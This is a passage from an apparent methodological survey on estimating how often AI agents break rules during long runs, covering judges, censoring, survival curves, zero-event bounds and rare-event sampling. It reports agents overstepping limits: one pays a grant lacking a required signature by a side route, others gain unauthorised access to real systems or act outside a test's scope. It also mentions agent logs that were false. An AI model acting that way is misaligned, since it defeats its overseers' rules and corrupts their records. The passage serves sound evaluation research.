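One remedy is to check the state of the environment instead of relying only on a judge's reading of the log. For example, checking whether the agent changed a forbidden file works the same way at step 10 and at step 1,000. Such a check still works when the log is false, as about 7% of the transcripts were in one incident. The system built by Sun and colleagues computes a short fingerprint of the phone's system files at each step, which can reveal a changed setting that never appears on the screen. It also searches the visible text for sensitive details such as card numbers. Adding these checks to a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its accuracy on whole runs from 60% to 72%. The system flags a run if either the checks or the judge flag it, so it catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

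State checks find only violations that leave a trace. In *ScopeBench*, searching the logs for the secret code would have found only 46 of the 331 runs that the judge flagged. A trace can also appear late. In one run without the restriction, the agent reassigned the support ticket at step 22 and wrote down the code at step 26. If the rule had been in force, a check on the written answer would have dated the violation four steps too late.

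When violations are rare, a person can check every flagged step. In the Pinterest example, this means reading about 2,000 steps out of a million. Checking removes the false alarms but doesn't find violations that were never flagged. Dobi and colleagues report that most of their false alarms are borderline cases, so checking flags also brings back the disagreements about the rule.

Researchers can shuffle the steps and hide their positions and any earlier flags, so that labellers don't, for example, expect a violation because a step came late. Short extracts may also help a model label steps correctly, because it has less text to search. *LIFT* (2026), which studied judges of written instructions, found that a judge's errors came mostly from failing to find the relevant passage rather than from misjudging it.

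A step can be impossible to judge without its context. In *ScopeJudge*, judges that saw a general policy and the agent's next action, but not the user's request, caught almost no violations. A labeller therefore needs at least the request and the rules, and also some of the history to judge a leak that takes several steps. But the labeller can tell from the length of that history how far into the run the step occurs. A short factual record of what the agent has read and changed so far would reveal less about this. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving judges a similar record, but haven't tested it.

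The most direct remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for early and late steps, and correct each part of the run with its own rates. Fiedler shows that using one shared correction to compare two AI models is risky. In a test with biology questions, it ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence, because the judge's accuracy differed between them. The same can happen with two parts of a run. Suppose the true hazard falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The judge will flag 0.3% of early steps and 0.4% of late ones. If the analyst measured the false-alarm rate only on early steps and subtracts 0.1% from both figures, the hazard will appear to rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

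Calibrating by position in the run takes many labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 steps contains about ten violations, or about five for each half of the run, far too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers can plant known violations at different points in the run, as Martin and Roger did in their tests, but planted violations may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own.

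Another way is to sample suspicious steps more heavily and then give them less weight in the estimate. At Pinterest, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, so a sample of 10,000 steps might contain 60 to 110 violations. Steps that look harmless still need some chance of being selected, because they include the violations that a judge misses. Dobi and colleagues also repeat the comparison with human labels whenever the labelling model changes, since an update can alter its error rates.

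## Runs that end early

The estimated hazard depends on which runs the analyst counts at each step, even when every label is correct. Agents finish their tasks, refuse to go on, crash or run out of budget, so far fewer runs reach step 90 than step 10. Each run that ends without a violation is right-censored, which means the analyst can't see whether the agent would have broken the rule later.

### Estimating a hazard by hand

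Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs, each with a limit of five steps. The agent breaks the rule in three runs, six end before step 5 without a violation, and one reaches step 5 without a violation.

| Step | Runs under way | First violations | Clean runs ending here | Hazard | Chance of being clean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 72% |
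| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 72% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 36% |

The second column is the risk set. A run that ends at step 2 without a violation is in the risk set at step 2, because the agent could have broken the rule there, but not from step 3 onward. If n(t) runs are in the risk set at step t and d(t) of them have their first violation there, the estimated hazard is d(t)/n(t).

The last column multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

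S(t) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × … × (1 − d(t)/n(t)).

At step 5 this is 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 36%. Plotting it against t gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. The 36% implies that 64% of runs would have a violation by step 5 if they all lasted that long, whereas 30% of the actual runs had one. The 64% is a good estimate only if the runs that ended early were as risky as those that continued.

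Dividing each step's violations by the ten runs that started would give 10% at steps 1, 3 and 5, so the risk would look constant even though the estimated hazard rose from 10% to 20% to 50%. Ten runs are too few to make the 50% reliable, but the same mistake can hide rising risk in large samples. If half of 1,000 runs finish and the hazard for the remaining runs then doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, about two runs per step have their first violation both before and after the change, so dividing by 1,000 gives 0.2% each time.

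Another mistake is to treat the end of a censored run as the event. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured how long an agent's memory system took to retire a stored shortcut that was no longer worth using. Some shortcuts were still in use when the data ended. The estimates that allowed for censoring were seven to eight times as long as a simple average that counted those shortcuts as retired when the data ended.

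### The same limit for every run

The waiting game that Bogdanov and colleagues ran avoids most of these problems by design. The event was taking the small reward, and agents had no task to finish early and no option to refuse. Almost every run without the event reached the 20-step limit, and only 15 of the 84,540 runs were invalid. The risk set at each step therefore contained nearly every agent that hadn't yet taken the small reward, so the high hazard at the first step can't be a result of some kinds of run dropping out before others.

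To compare conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues made one row of data for each step of each run, with a 1 where the agent gave in and a 0 elsewhere. They then fitted a logistic regression:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β × X.

α(t) takes a separate value at each step, so the baseline hazard can have any shape. X describes the condition, and β measures its effect. For example, the odds of giving in at each step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. The model assumes this factor is the same at every step, so it can't detect when a condition makes only the late steps riskier.

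Bouke requires a limit of this kind for estimating hazards from logs, and the design must fix it in advance, whatever happens in the run. *How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) points out that in medicine, a fixed end date for a study usually serves the same purpose. The agent may know the limit, as it did in the waiting game. But Bouke warns that an agent may then behave differently as the limit approaches, so the hazards from a 20-step game might not apply to a 40-step one.

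Summary statistics can mislead even when runs have a fixed limit. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the agents that gave in did so after a median of about 17 steps. But more than a third of those agents gave in at the first step, and the average wait over all runs, 16.47 steps, implies that the agents that gave in waited no more than about five steps on average. The 17 may be an average of medians that counted agents that never gave in as though they had done so at the limit. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, a companion study, reports a median of about 14.8 minutes, but 75.9% of its agents never gave in, so the true median lies beyond the end of the game.

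### Why runs end

Most agents can stop in more ways than agents in the waiting game can. The estimated hazard applies to runs that ended early only if, had they gone on, their risk of breaking the rule would have been the same as in the runs that continued. Otherwise, the censoring is informative.

| Why a run ends | Which runs tend to leave | Effect on the measured hazard later on |
|---|---|---|
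| The agent completes the task | Easy ones | Too high, if hard tasks are riskier |
| The agent refuses or asks for help | Those with cautious agents, or at a dead end | Too high if caution varies between agents; too low if agents stop just before the danger |
| A fixed step limit | All of them, at the same step | None before the limit |
| A limit on tokens, time or cost | Slow or wordy ones | Too low, if these are the ones in trouble |
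| A crash | Random ones, or those in which the agent broke something | None if random; too low if reckless agents cause crashes |
| A monitor stops the agent | Dangerous-looking ones | Too low |
| A person steps in | Those in trouble, or those that have done enough | Either |
| The violation itself | Those with a violation | None for first violations, but repeat violations disappear |

A budget doesn't always fix the number of steps in a run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a guide to the institute's evaluation software, gives an example in which a model has to give up after 30 messages. If each message is a step, all runs have the same horizon. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, whichever came first. An agent that reads large files can reach a token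 limit after far fewer steps than one that doesn't. If agents read more when they are stuck, stuck agents will be underrepresented in the late steps.

However, an evaluator can stop the whole experiment once it has produced, say, 50 violations. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that clinical trials often stop after a set number of events and that the hazard can still be estimated. The stopping time depends on the events, but it doesn't single out the patients who were about to have an event.

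Refusals are much harder to treat as neutral. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents sometimes stopped when run without persistence on tasks where the persistent run broke the rule. In a judged sample of these stopped runs, 88% cited the rule or a missing approval, so the agents stopped because of the same conflict that could have led to a violation. Anthropic found that when its coding agent stopped by itself in ordinary use, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time and for approval 11% of the time. When an agent stops to ask for a password, its run drops out of the data at a point where a less careful agent might go looking for one.

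People also stop agents for reasons connected with risk. According to Anthropic, new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and interruptions were more common on complex tasks. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Coding all of these as "stopped by user" mixes runs that were going badly with runs that had gone well. An interruption also needn't end the run, since some users give a correction and then let the agent carry on.

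### Apparent escalation when easy runs finish

Suppose 70% of runs involve easy tasks and finish at step 30, with a constant hazard of 0.05% per step. The other 30% involve hard tasks and continue to step 100, with a constant hazard of 0.55% per step. Nobody has recorded which tasks are hard.

With 1,000 runs, the pooled hazard starts at 0.20% and is about 0.19% at step 30. At step 31 it nearly triples to 0.55%, because only hard runs remain, although no run has become riskier. The number of first violations per step falls from about 1.75 to 1.4, so an analyst who divided by all 1,000 runs would wrongly conclude that the risk had dropped by a fifth.

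The jump also affects the Kaplan–Meier curve, which implies that 36% of runs would have a violation by step 100 if they all lasted that long. Based on the runs' real hazards, the figure would be 16%. Because the easy runs stop at step 30, 14% of runs actually have a violation.

If the log does record difficulty, the analyst can solve this problem by forming separate risk sets for easy and hard runs, and finds a constant hazard in each. The runs that end early then need to resemble those that continue only within each group, so it helps to record anything known at the start that could affect both how long a run lasts and how risky it is.

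### Hidden escalation when a monitor steps in

A good monitor has the opposite effect, because it removes the most dangerous runs. Suppose 900 runs start with a hazard of 0.1% and 100 with a hazard of 1.1%, which makes the pooled hazard 0.2%. At step 10, a monitor shuts down all 100 risky runs. At the same step, the agents gain access to customer data, and the hazard of each remaining run doubles to 0.2%, so the pooled hazard stays the same.

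The 900 ordinary runs now have a hazard of 0.2%, the same as the pooled hazard at the start. A chart of the pooled hazard would look level even though the hazard of every remaining run has doubled. Without the monitor, the pooled hazard would have risen to about 0.38%.

The monitor worked as intended, and anyone who deploys the agent with the same monitor may care only about the 0.2%. But the chart is not reliable evidence of how the agent would behave if the monitor failed. An evaluator can test that by letting the monitor record its alarms without acting on them.

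### When the error ends the run

In one environment of *MetaAct*, a simulated science laboratory, an agent had to select a thermometer before selecting the object to measure. Selecting the object first could end the run almost immediately. This explains the earlier gap between 220 actions without added constraints and 625 with software that blocked the mistake.

If 14 of the 20 runs in each group had contained one such error, the rate per action would have been 6.4% in the short runs and 2.2% in the long ones, even though the same share of runs went wrong. The constrained agents actually made no such errors, so they did better on both measures, but if the groups had been closer, the choice of measure could have decided which did better. In an online shop with a limit of 15 steps, each group took between 579 and 744 actions, and the rates per action and per run led to the same conclusion.

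*MetaAct* also plots when the first violation came, as a share of the run's length. This measure can mislead when used to look for escalation if errors end runs. The unconstrained runs averaged 11 actions, so an error one or two actions before the end of a run that long falls 80% to 90% of the way through. The violation would look late even if the agent had made its mistake at the first opportunity. Counting actions from the start of the run, with a proper risk set, avoids this problem.

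### What the data cannot show

The times and causes of run endings in a log are not enough to tell whether censoring is informative. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, and the argument carries over to agents. Suppose each run has two times: the step at which it would first break the rule if nothing else could stop it, and the step at which it would end if it never broke the rule. The log contains only the earlier of the two.

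Tsiatis showed that, for any pattern of endings, some model with independent hidden times reproduces the pattern exactly. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is false.

The easy and hard runs are an example. If the log doesn't record difficulty, 1,000 identical runs could produce the same counts at every step, provided their hazard rose from 0.19% to 0.55% at step 31 and most of them happened to finish at step 30 for unrelated reasons. The hazard would then nearly triple during a run, whereas the easy and hard runs involve no escalation, and a larger sample wouldn't help to distinguish the two explanations.

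The example in Tsiatis's own paper also produces apparent escalation. The chance that the first hidden time exceeds x and the second exceeds y is

exp(−0.1x − 0.2y − θxy),

where θ controls how strongly the two are connected. Taken alone, the first cause has a constant hazard of 0.1. But an individual who has escaped the second cause until time t has a hazard of 0.1 + θt from the first. If θ is 0.02, an analyst who assumes independence will conclude that the hazard doubles by time 5 and triples by time 10. In terms of agents, the runs that take longest to stop are the ones most prone to violations, just as in the example with hard tasks.

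The result may not apply when additional information is available. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses two recorded variables, each of which can affect one hidden time but not the other. With an assumption about the form of the dependence, these variables let a researcher recover both distributions over the period the data cover. The data can sometimes contradict the assumptions. For agents, server speed might qualify as one of the variables, since it can change when a time limit ends a run without changing the agent's choices. A variable that affects violations but not stopping is harder to find.

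### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the runs that ended early can calculate the figure for two extreme cases: none of those runs would ever have had a violation, or all of them would have had one at the very next step. The true figure lies between these two results, which are known as Peterson's bounds.

In the example with easy and hard runs, the bounds on the share with a violation by step 100 are 14% and 83%. The correct answer, 16%, is inside this range, but the range is too wide to narrow the answer much. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) notes that Peterson's bounds widen with time. In this example, they are equal through step 30, because no clean run has ended yet, and then move far apart at step 31. The bounds are therefore least useful for the late steps, which matter most for escalation.

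A modest assumption can narrow the limits. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) lets medical researchers set a plausible limit on how long patients could survive after dropping out. For agents, we might assume that runs that finish early would have been no riskier, if they had continued, than the runs that do continue. The upper limit in the example then falls from 83% to 36%, which is also the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Under this reasonable assumption, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore the worst case rather than the best estimate.

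Even the narrower range is too wide to show whether the risk escalates. At step 31, the hazard for all clean runs, including those that finished, could be from 0.15% to 0.55%. It was 0.19% at step 30, so it may have fallen, stayed the same or nearly tripled.

### Weighting the runs that remain

Another approach, inverse-probability weighting, uses the remaining runs to represent similar runs that ended early. It weights each remaining run by one divided by the probability that a run of its kind would still be under way.

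Suppose 90% of the 700 easy runs finish at step 30, while the other 70 and all 300 hard runs continue. For simplicity, this example ignores the few runs that have already had a violation. The unweighted hazard at step 31 is 0.46%, because 300 of the 370 remaining runs are hard. If we give each of the 70 easy runs a weight of ten, they count as 700 again, and the hazard returns to 0.20%.

This works only if the log records whatever connects stopping with risk, which here is difficulty. It also assumes that the 70 easy runs that continued resemble the 630 that finished. Some runs of each difficulty must also remain. In the original example, every easy run finished at step 30, so no easy runs were left to weight.

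Large weights also make the estimate unstable. If one of the 70 easy runs has a violation at step 31, that violation counts as ten and raises the estimated hazard at that step by one percentage point.

Evaluators have an advantage over doctors here because they can decide in advance when to stop observing. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied how many responses a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. Before sampling began, they set a limit on the number of responses to each prompt, using only the prompt. The weights were therefore known exactly rather than estimated, and the method could keep them small. Changing a limit after seeing some responses would have made the limit depend on the risk and invalidated the guarantee.

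An evaluator could similarly choose a random step limit before each agent run. The weights would then correct for runs cut off by the limit, but not for runs where the agent finishes or refuses before reaching it.

### Letting runs continue

Many evaluations stop a run at its first violation. This doesn't affect the estimated hazard of a first violation, because the run would leave the risk set at that point anyway, but it makes the repeat-violation rate impossible to measure.

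If runs continue after a violation, an analyst can remove the effect of a changing mix of runs by comparing early and late risk across all runs that lasted at least 60 steps, with or without a violation. In the example, this selects the 300 hard runs, whose hazard of a first violation is 0.55% both early and late. Selecting only runs that were still clean at step 60 can't work, because by definition they had no violations before then. Their early hazard is therefore zero, and any later violation looks like escalation.

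The comparison fails if a violation changes how long a run lasts. In the persistence experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents that broke the rule and reached the goal could stop, while the software kept sending obedient agents back to work. Selecting the longest runs would therefore favour obedient agents.

A run can safely continue after a violation only if the violation does no real damage. *Unfinished-Bench* used invented organisations, a simulated clock and containers without internet access, so an agent could release a forbidden payment without moving any money. If an agent in real use is leaking customer data, someone should stop it, even though the record will then lack the later steps.

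An evaluator can also restart agents that stop without a violation, to learn what would have happened next, but the result depends on the wording of the re-prompt. *Unfinished-Bench* tested a re-prompt that contained only a line saying it was an automated notice and not from the user. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without restarts, although the comparison could have missed small increases. When the re-prompt included the full instructions to finish the task, violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations.

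In one pair of runs, the agent's response to re-prompts differed depending on where it had read the rule. A small model, Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. When the rule was in an internal document, the agent stopped and reported the missing signature, but after the second re-prompt it sent the money through an option meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user had stated the same rule in the instructions, the agent still hadn't paid after six re-prompts. If both runs had ended at the first stop, they would have been recorded identically, as right-censored.

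## Estimating very small probabilities

Even if every run lasts equally long and every label is correct, an evaluator may find very few violations. Xu and Wu, for instance, found none in 840 office runs. An evaluator can still use a count of zero to put an upper limit on the hazard, but needs far more data to tell whether the hazard changes during a run.

### The rule of three

If the hazard is p at every step and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

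(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose an evaluator observes n independent steps, each with the same probability of a violation (the hazard), and sees no violations. The 95% upper confidence bound on the hazard is then about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the hazard were higher than this bound, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

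Observing no violations in 100,000 steps therefore limits a constant hazard to about 0.003% per step, which still allows up to about a 3% chance of a violation over a run of 1,000 steps.

How widely this result applies depends on how the steps were divided into runs. If they came from 100 runs of 1,000 steps, the evaluator can apply the rule to whole runs and get the same 3%. This requires the runs to be independent but allows the hazard to change within a run. If the steps came from 10,000 runs of ten steps, the 3% depends entirely on the assumption that the hazard stays constant after step 10, where there are no data.

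Only steps at which the agent could have broken the rule should count towards n. If 1% of the 100,000 steps offered an opportunity, the limit is 0.3% per opportunity. If the judge misses half of all violations, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

The evaluator also has to fix the size of the test in advance, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for a similar zero-event test. Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.11%, and an evaluator tests it in batches of 3,000 steps until one batch has no violations. Each batch has a 3.7% chance of being clean, so the evaluator will probably find a clean one within 19 batches. Publishing only that batch would support the false claim that the hazard is at most 0.1%.

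### Why a trend needs more data than a level

To test for escalation, an analyst can split runs of equal length into two halves and compare the number of first violations in each. If the hazard is small and level, each violation is equally likely to fall in either half. If it doubles in the second half, two thirds of the violations should fall there. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs about

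N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

violations, where q is the share expected in the second half. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With q at two thirds, N is 68.

The table gives approximate requirements for an average hazard of one violation per 10,000 steps. The formula is less accurate for smaller counts, so those entries are slightly above its values.

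| Late hazard compared with early | Violations needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| Twice as high | 70 | 700,000 |
| Three times as high | 30 | 300,000 |
| Five times as high | 17 | 170,000 |
| Ten times as high | 9 | 90,000 |

If the chance of a violation is the same at every step, 30,000 steps without one are enough to put an upper bound of one in 10,000 on that chance. Detecting a doubling around that rate takes 23 times as many steps.

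Comparing two models takes many more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 responses, all harmless, put an upper limit of 1% on that rate. Showing that a new model has halved a 1% rate takes 4,670 prompts for each model, which would produce about 70 harmful responses across both models.

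Runs that end early make a trend harder to detect, because they leave fewer late steps. If only one step in 20 belongs to the late part of a run, detecting a doubling of the violation rate takes about 220 violations instead of 70.

With very few violations, even a lopsided result is weak evidence. Suppose all five violations in a test came in the first half. Under a level hazard, all five would fall in the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06, so even this most uneven split isn't significant at the 5% level. But the result doesn't show that the hazard is level. If the late hazard were a fifth of the early one, all five violations would fall in the first half 40% of the time.

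### Choosing the cut afterwards

The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the halfway point before seeing the data. An analyst who sees the data first can nearly always find a dividing point that suggests escalation. For example, dividing the runs just before the earliest violation makes the hazard appear to rise from zero. If five violations fall at random in runs of 100 steps, the earliest comes at about step 17 on average, so there will often be a long period without violations before it.

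Significance tests don't protect against this if the analyst tries several cut points. Suppose the hazard is constant, there are plenty of violations, and the analyst tests whether the hazard differs before and after step 10, step 20, and so on up to step 90. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one false positive across the nine tests is about 25%. Half of those false positives will look like escalation.

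The simplest solution is to choose the cut in advance, such as the step where the agent first gets access to customer data. An analyst who must search for a cut can instead move the violations to random steps within the risk set many times, repeat the whole search each time, and count how often chance produces an equally large difference.

### Studying runs because they went wrong

Selecting runs can produce apparent escalation more reliably than selecting a cut. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.2%, 181 of 1,000 runs have a violation within 100 steps. If a researcher studies only those 181 runs, the estimated hazard rises from 1.1% at step 1 to 2.1% at step 50 and 10% at step 91. It reaches 100% at step 100, because any run in this group with no violation in the first 99 steps must have one at the last step.

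Studying failed runs is still the best way to learn how an agent went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a test, some of which affected real people. AISI made 43 runs in total, and a hazard estimate would also need the other 34.

Neither the incident reports that Bouke examined nor *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, includes runs without incidents, so neither can be used to calculate a failure rate. The number of incidents is also uncertain because monitoring can be incomplete. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases.

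The estimated rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth case elsewhere, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this rate is lower mostly because the larger search included transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

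### When a clean result is informative

How much a clean test should reassure us depends on how common we thought violations might be. Kaur compares two possibilities: that a model produces harmful responses at rate p, or at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the lower rate increase by a factor of

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n.

If a model passes 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is p/2 rather than p rise by a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Similarly, 100,000 steps without a violation raise the odds that the chance of a violation per step is half of one in 10,000, rather than one in 10,000, by a factor of about 150. If the two candidates are one in a million and half that, the factor is only 1.05.

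Kaur finds that one observed failure is more informative than any number of successes only when failures are rare, although researchers often treat this as true in general. When 520 prompts are used to decide between a failure rate of p and a rate half as high, seeing no harmful responses is stronger evidence than seeing one if p is above about 0.13%. If p is above about 0.27%, a single harmful response even favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would usually have produced more.

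To increase the odds tenfold, an evaluator needs about 460 clean prompts if p is 1%, but about 46,000 if it is 0.01%. Comparing p with a rate of zero would only halve these numbers. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. The largest benchmark in the sample had 2,100 prompts.

A more demanding test can provide more evidence than a larger one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts would get a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. But if the team would succeed with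 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would raise the odds only 1.5-fold.

Evaluators can learn these percentages only by trying the procedure on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and they rarely report doing so. They must also count trials correctly. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts as one trial if the expert bases each attempt on the response to the last. Each step of an agent's run similarly depends on earlier steps, which is another reason to apply the rule of three to whole runs.

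### Forty zeros and two answers

A test that finds no violations in single actions may reveal little about a violation that takes several. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this with results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who divided a difficult task into four milestones and started an agent ten times at the beginning of each. Two early Gemini models each failed all 40 attempts.

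Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

The highest success rate consistent with the 40 zeros is about 8.8% at each milestone, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of such a streak beginning at any given attempt is at most 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. A streak could begin at 166 of the 169 attempts, so the total risk is at most 166 × 0.006%, or just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185 attempts.

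If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the sequence. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and above 1% in 11. From the same 40 zeros, we can therefore certify only ten attempts, compared with 169 if the agent loses its progress after a failure.

The two cases also differ in whether the risk rises over repeated attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, an agent that loses its progress has about a 0.006% chance of completing the task at the fourth attempt, and about the same chance at the tenth. For an agent that keeps its progress, the chance rises from 0.006% at the fourth attempt to 0.29% at the tenth, nearly fifty times as high, even though its success rate per milestone hasn't changed. The task measured ability rather than obedience, but a leak can work the same way. If an agent saves customer data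 to a file and then fails to send it, the file may still be there for the next attempt.

These certificates assume that an agent does no better at a milestone it reaches by itself than at one the evaluator has prepared. The 40 zeros can't show whether this is true, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite evidence that milestone tests can underestimate success on complete tasks. The calculation is also invalid if attempts succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where the agent passes every milestone in 8.8% of campaigns and none in the rest, its chance of completing the task is 8.8%, regardless of how its progress is stored.

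### Zeros without denominators

Many published zeros don't include enough information for any of these calculations. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for one safety claim from each of eight AI developers in documents published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three claims included a count, and four, from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, included no denominator. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral.

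The three counts were small. OpenAI reported no successes in ten runs of one task, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Google DeepMind's model solved none of 13 hacking challenges, and Anthropic's solved none of four in 30 tries at each. For Anthropic's result, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar challenges the model could solve is 53%. If all 120 tries had been independent, the upper limit on the success rate per try would be 2.5%. Like the milestones, these tests mostly measured what a model could do, not whether it would break a rule.

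Microsoft reported a 0% failure rate for self-harm. Without the number of tests, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate or tell whether the 0% was exact or rounded down from a figure such as 0.4%. Singh notes that the missing denominators may appear elsewhere in the developers' documents. The search favoured claims of zero or nearly zero, so it doesn't show how common leaving them out is. Kaur separately reviewed nine developer documents and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful responses and an exact denominator.

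Reporting the number of steps alongside a count of zero violations isn't enough if the check never ran. *Silent Success* (2026), a study of automatic checks on software releases, distinguishes three reasons for a count of zero: some inputs could have broken the rule but none did, no input could have broken it, or the software never applied it. Only the first is evidence of safety. The paper recommends testing each check with an input on which nothing runs, to make sure the check doesn't report a pass.

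### Reaching rarer events

Ordinary sampling is impractical for very rare violations, since an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion runs to see once. Importance sampling changes the model so that the event becomes common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the original model produces a particular rule-breaking sequence of actions with a probability of one in 10 million, and the altered model produces it with a probability of one in 100. Each time the sequence appears in the altered model's output, it counts as 0.00001 of a violation. The average of these counts over all samples estimates the original model's probability of a violation.

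In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. For events that rare, the margin of error that covered 95% of repeated estimates was typically about 16-fold in either direction on the smaller of the two models tested.

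The method assumes that the altered model can reach the event in all the important ways that the original can. If half of the original's violations involve email and the other half involve a file-sharing service, but the altered model only uses email, the estimate will be half the true value. If the altered model uses the file-sharing service very rarely, a single such case gets a very large weight and can dominate the result. The weights are harder to control in long runs because the correction multiplies over every token. A 2% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 400 million over 1,000 tokens.

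The experiments used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading agents, and studied their text output from fixed prompts. An evaluator would need access to the model's weights and some measure of progress towards the event to guide the training. An agent's tools would also have to respond realistically to actions that the original model almost never takes.

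Splitting is an older method that divides a rare event into stages. For example, an agent might have to open a restricted database, copy records and send them out. If each stage has a 1% chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. An evaluator can save runs that reach each stage and restart many copies from there, so each stage needs only enough runs to measure a 1% chance. This assumes that the saved runs are representative and that the chosen stages include every important route to the violation. Evaluators can also extrapolate from more common events, which assumes that the same pattern continues where there are no data.

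All of these methods require the evaluator to name the event in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they find belongs to a new species. If 1,000 test sessions contain five kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

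Li and colleagues' limit stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops when it is low enough, which avoids the problem with the clean batch. Their basic method assumes that the test sessions are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as real use, and that someone can reliably recognise failures. Extensions allow for a different mix of tasks and for cheaper, imperfect labels. The result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If a developer treats every data leak as the same kind, fewer failures will count as new, and the limit will fall without the agent becoming safer. The limit does not measure how often known failures will recur, or when in a run they will occur.

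### Agents that recognise a test

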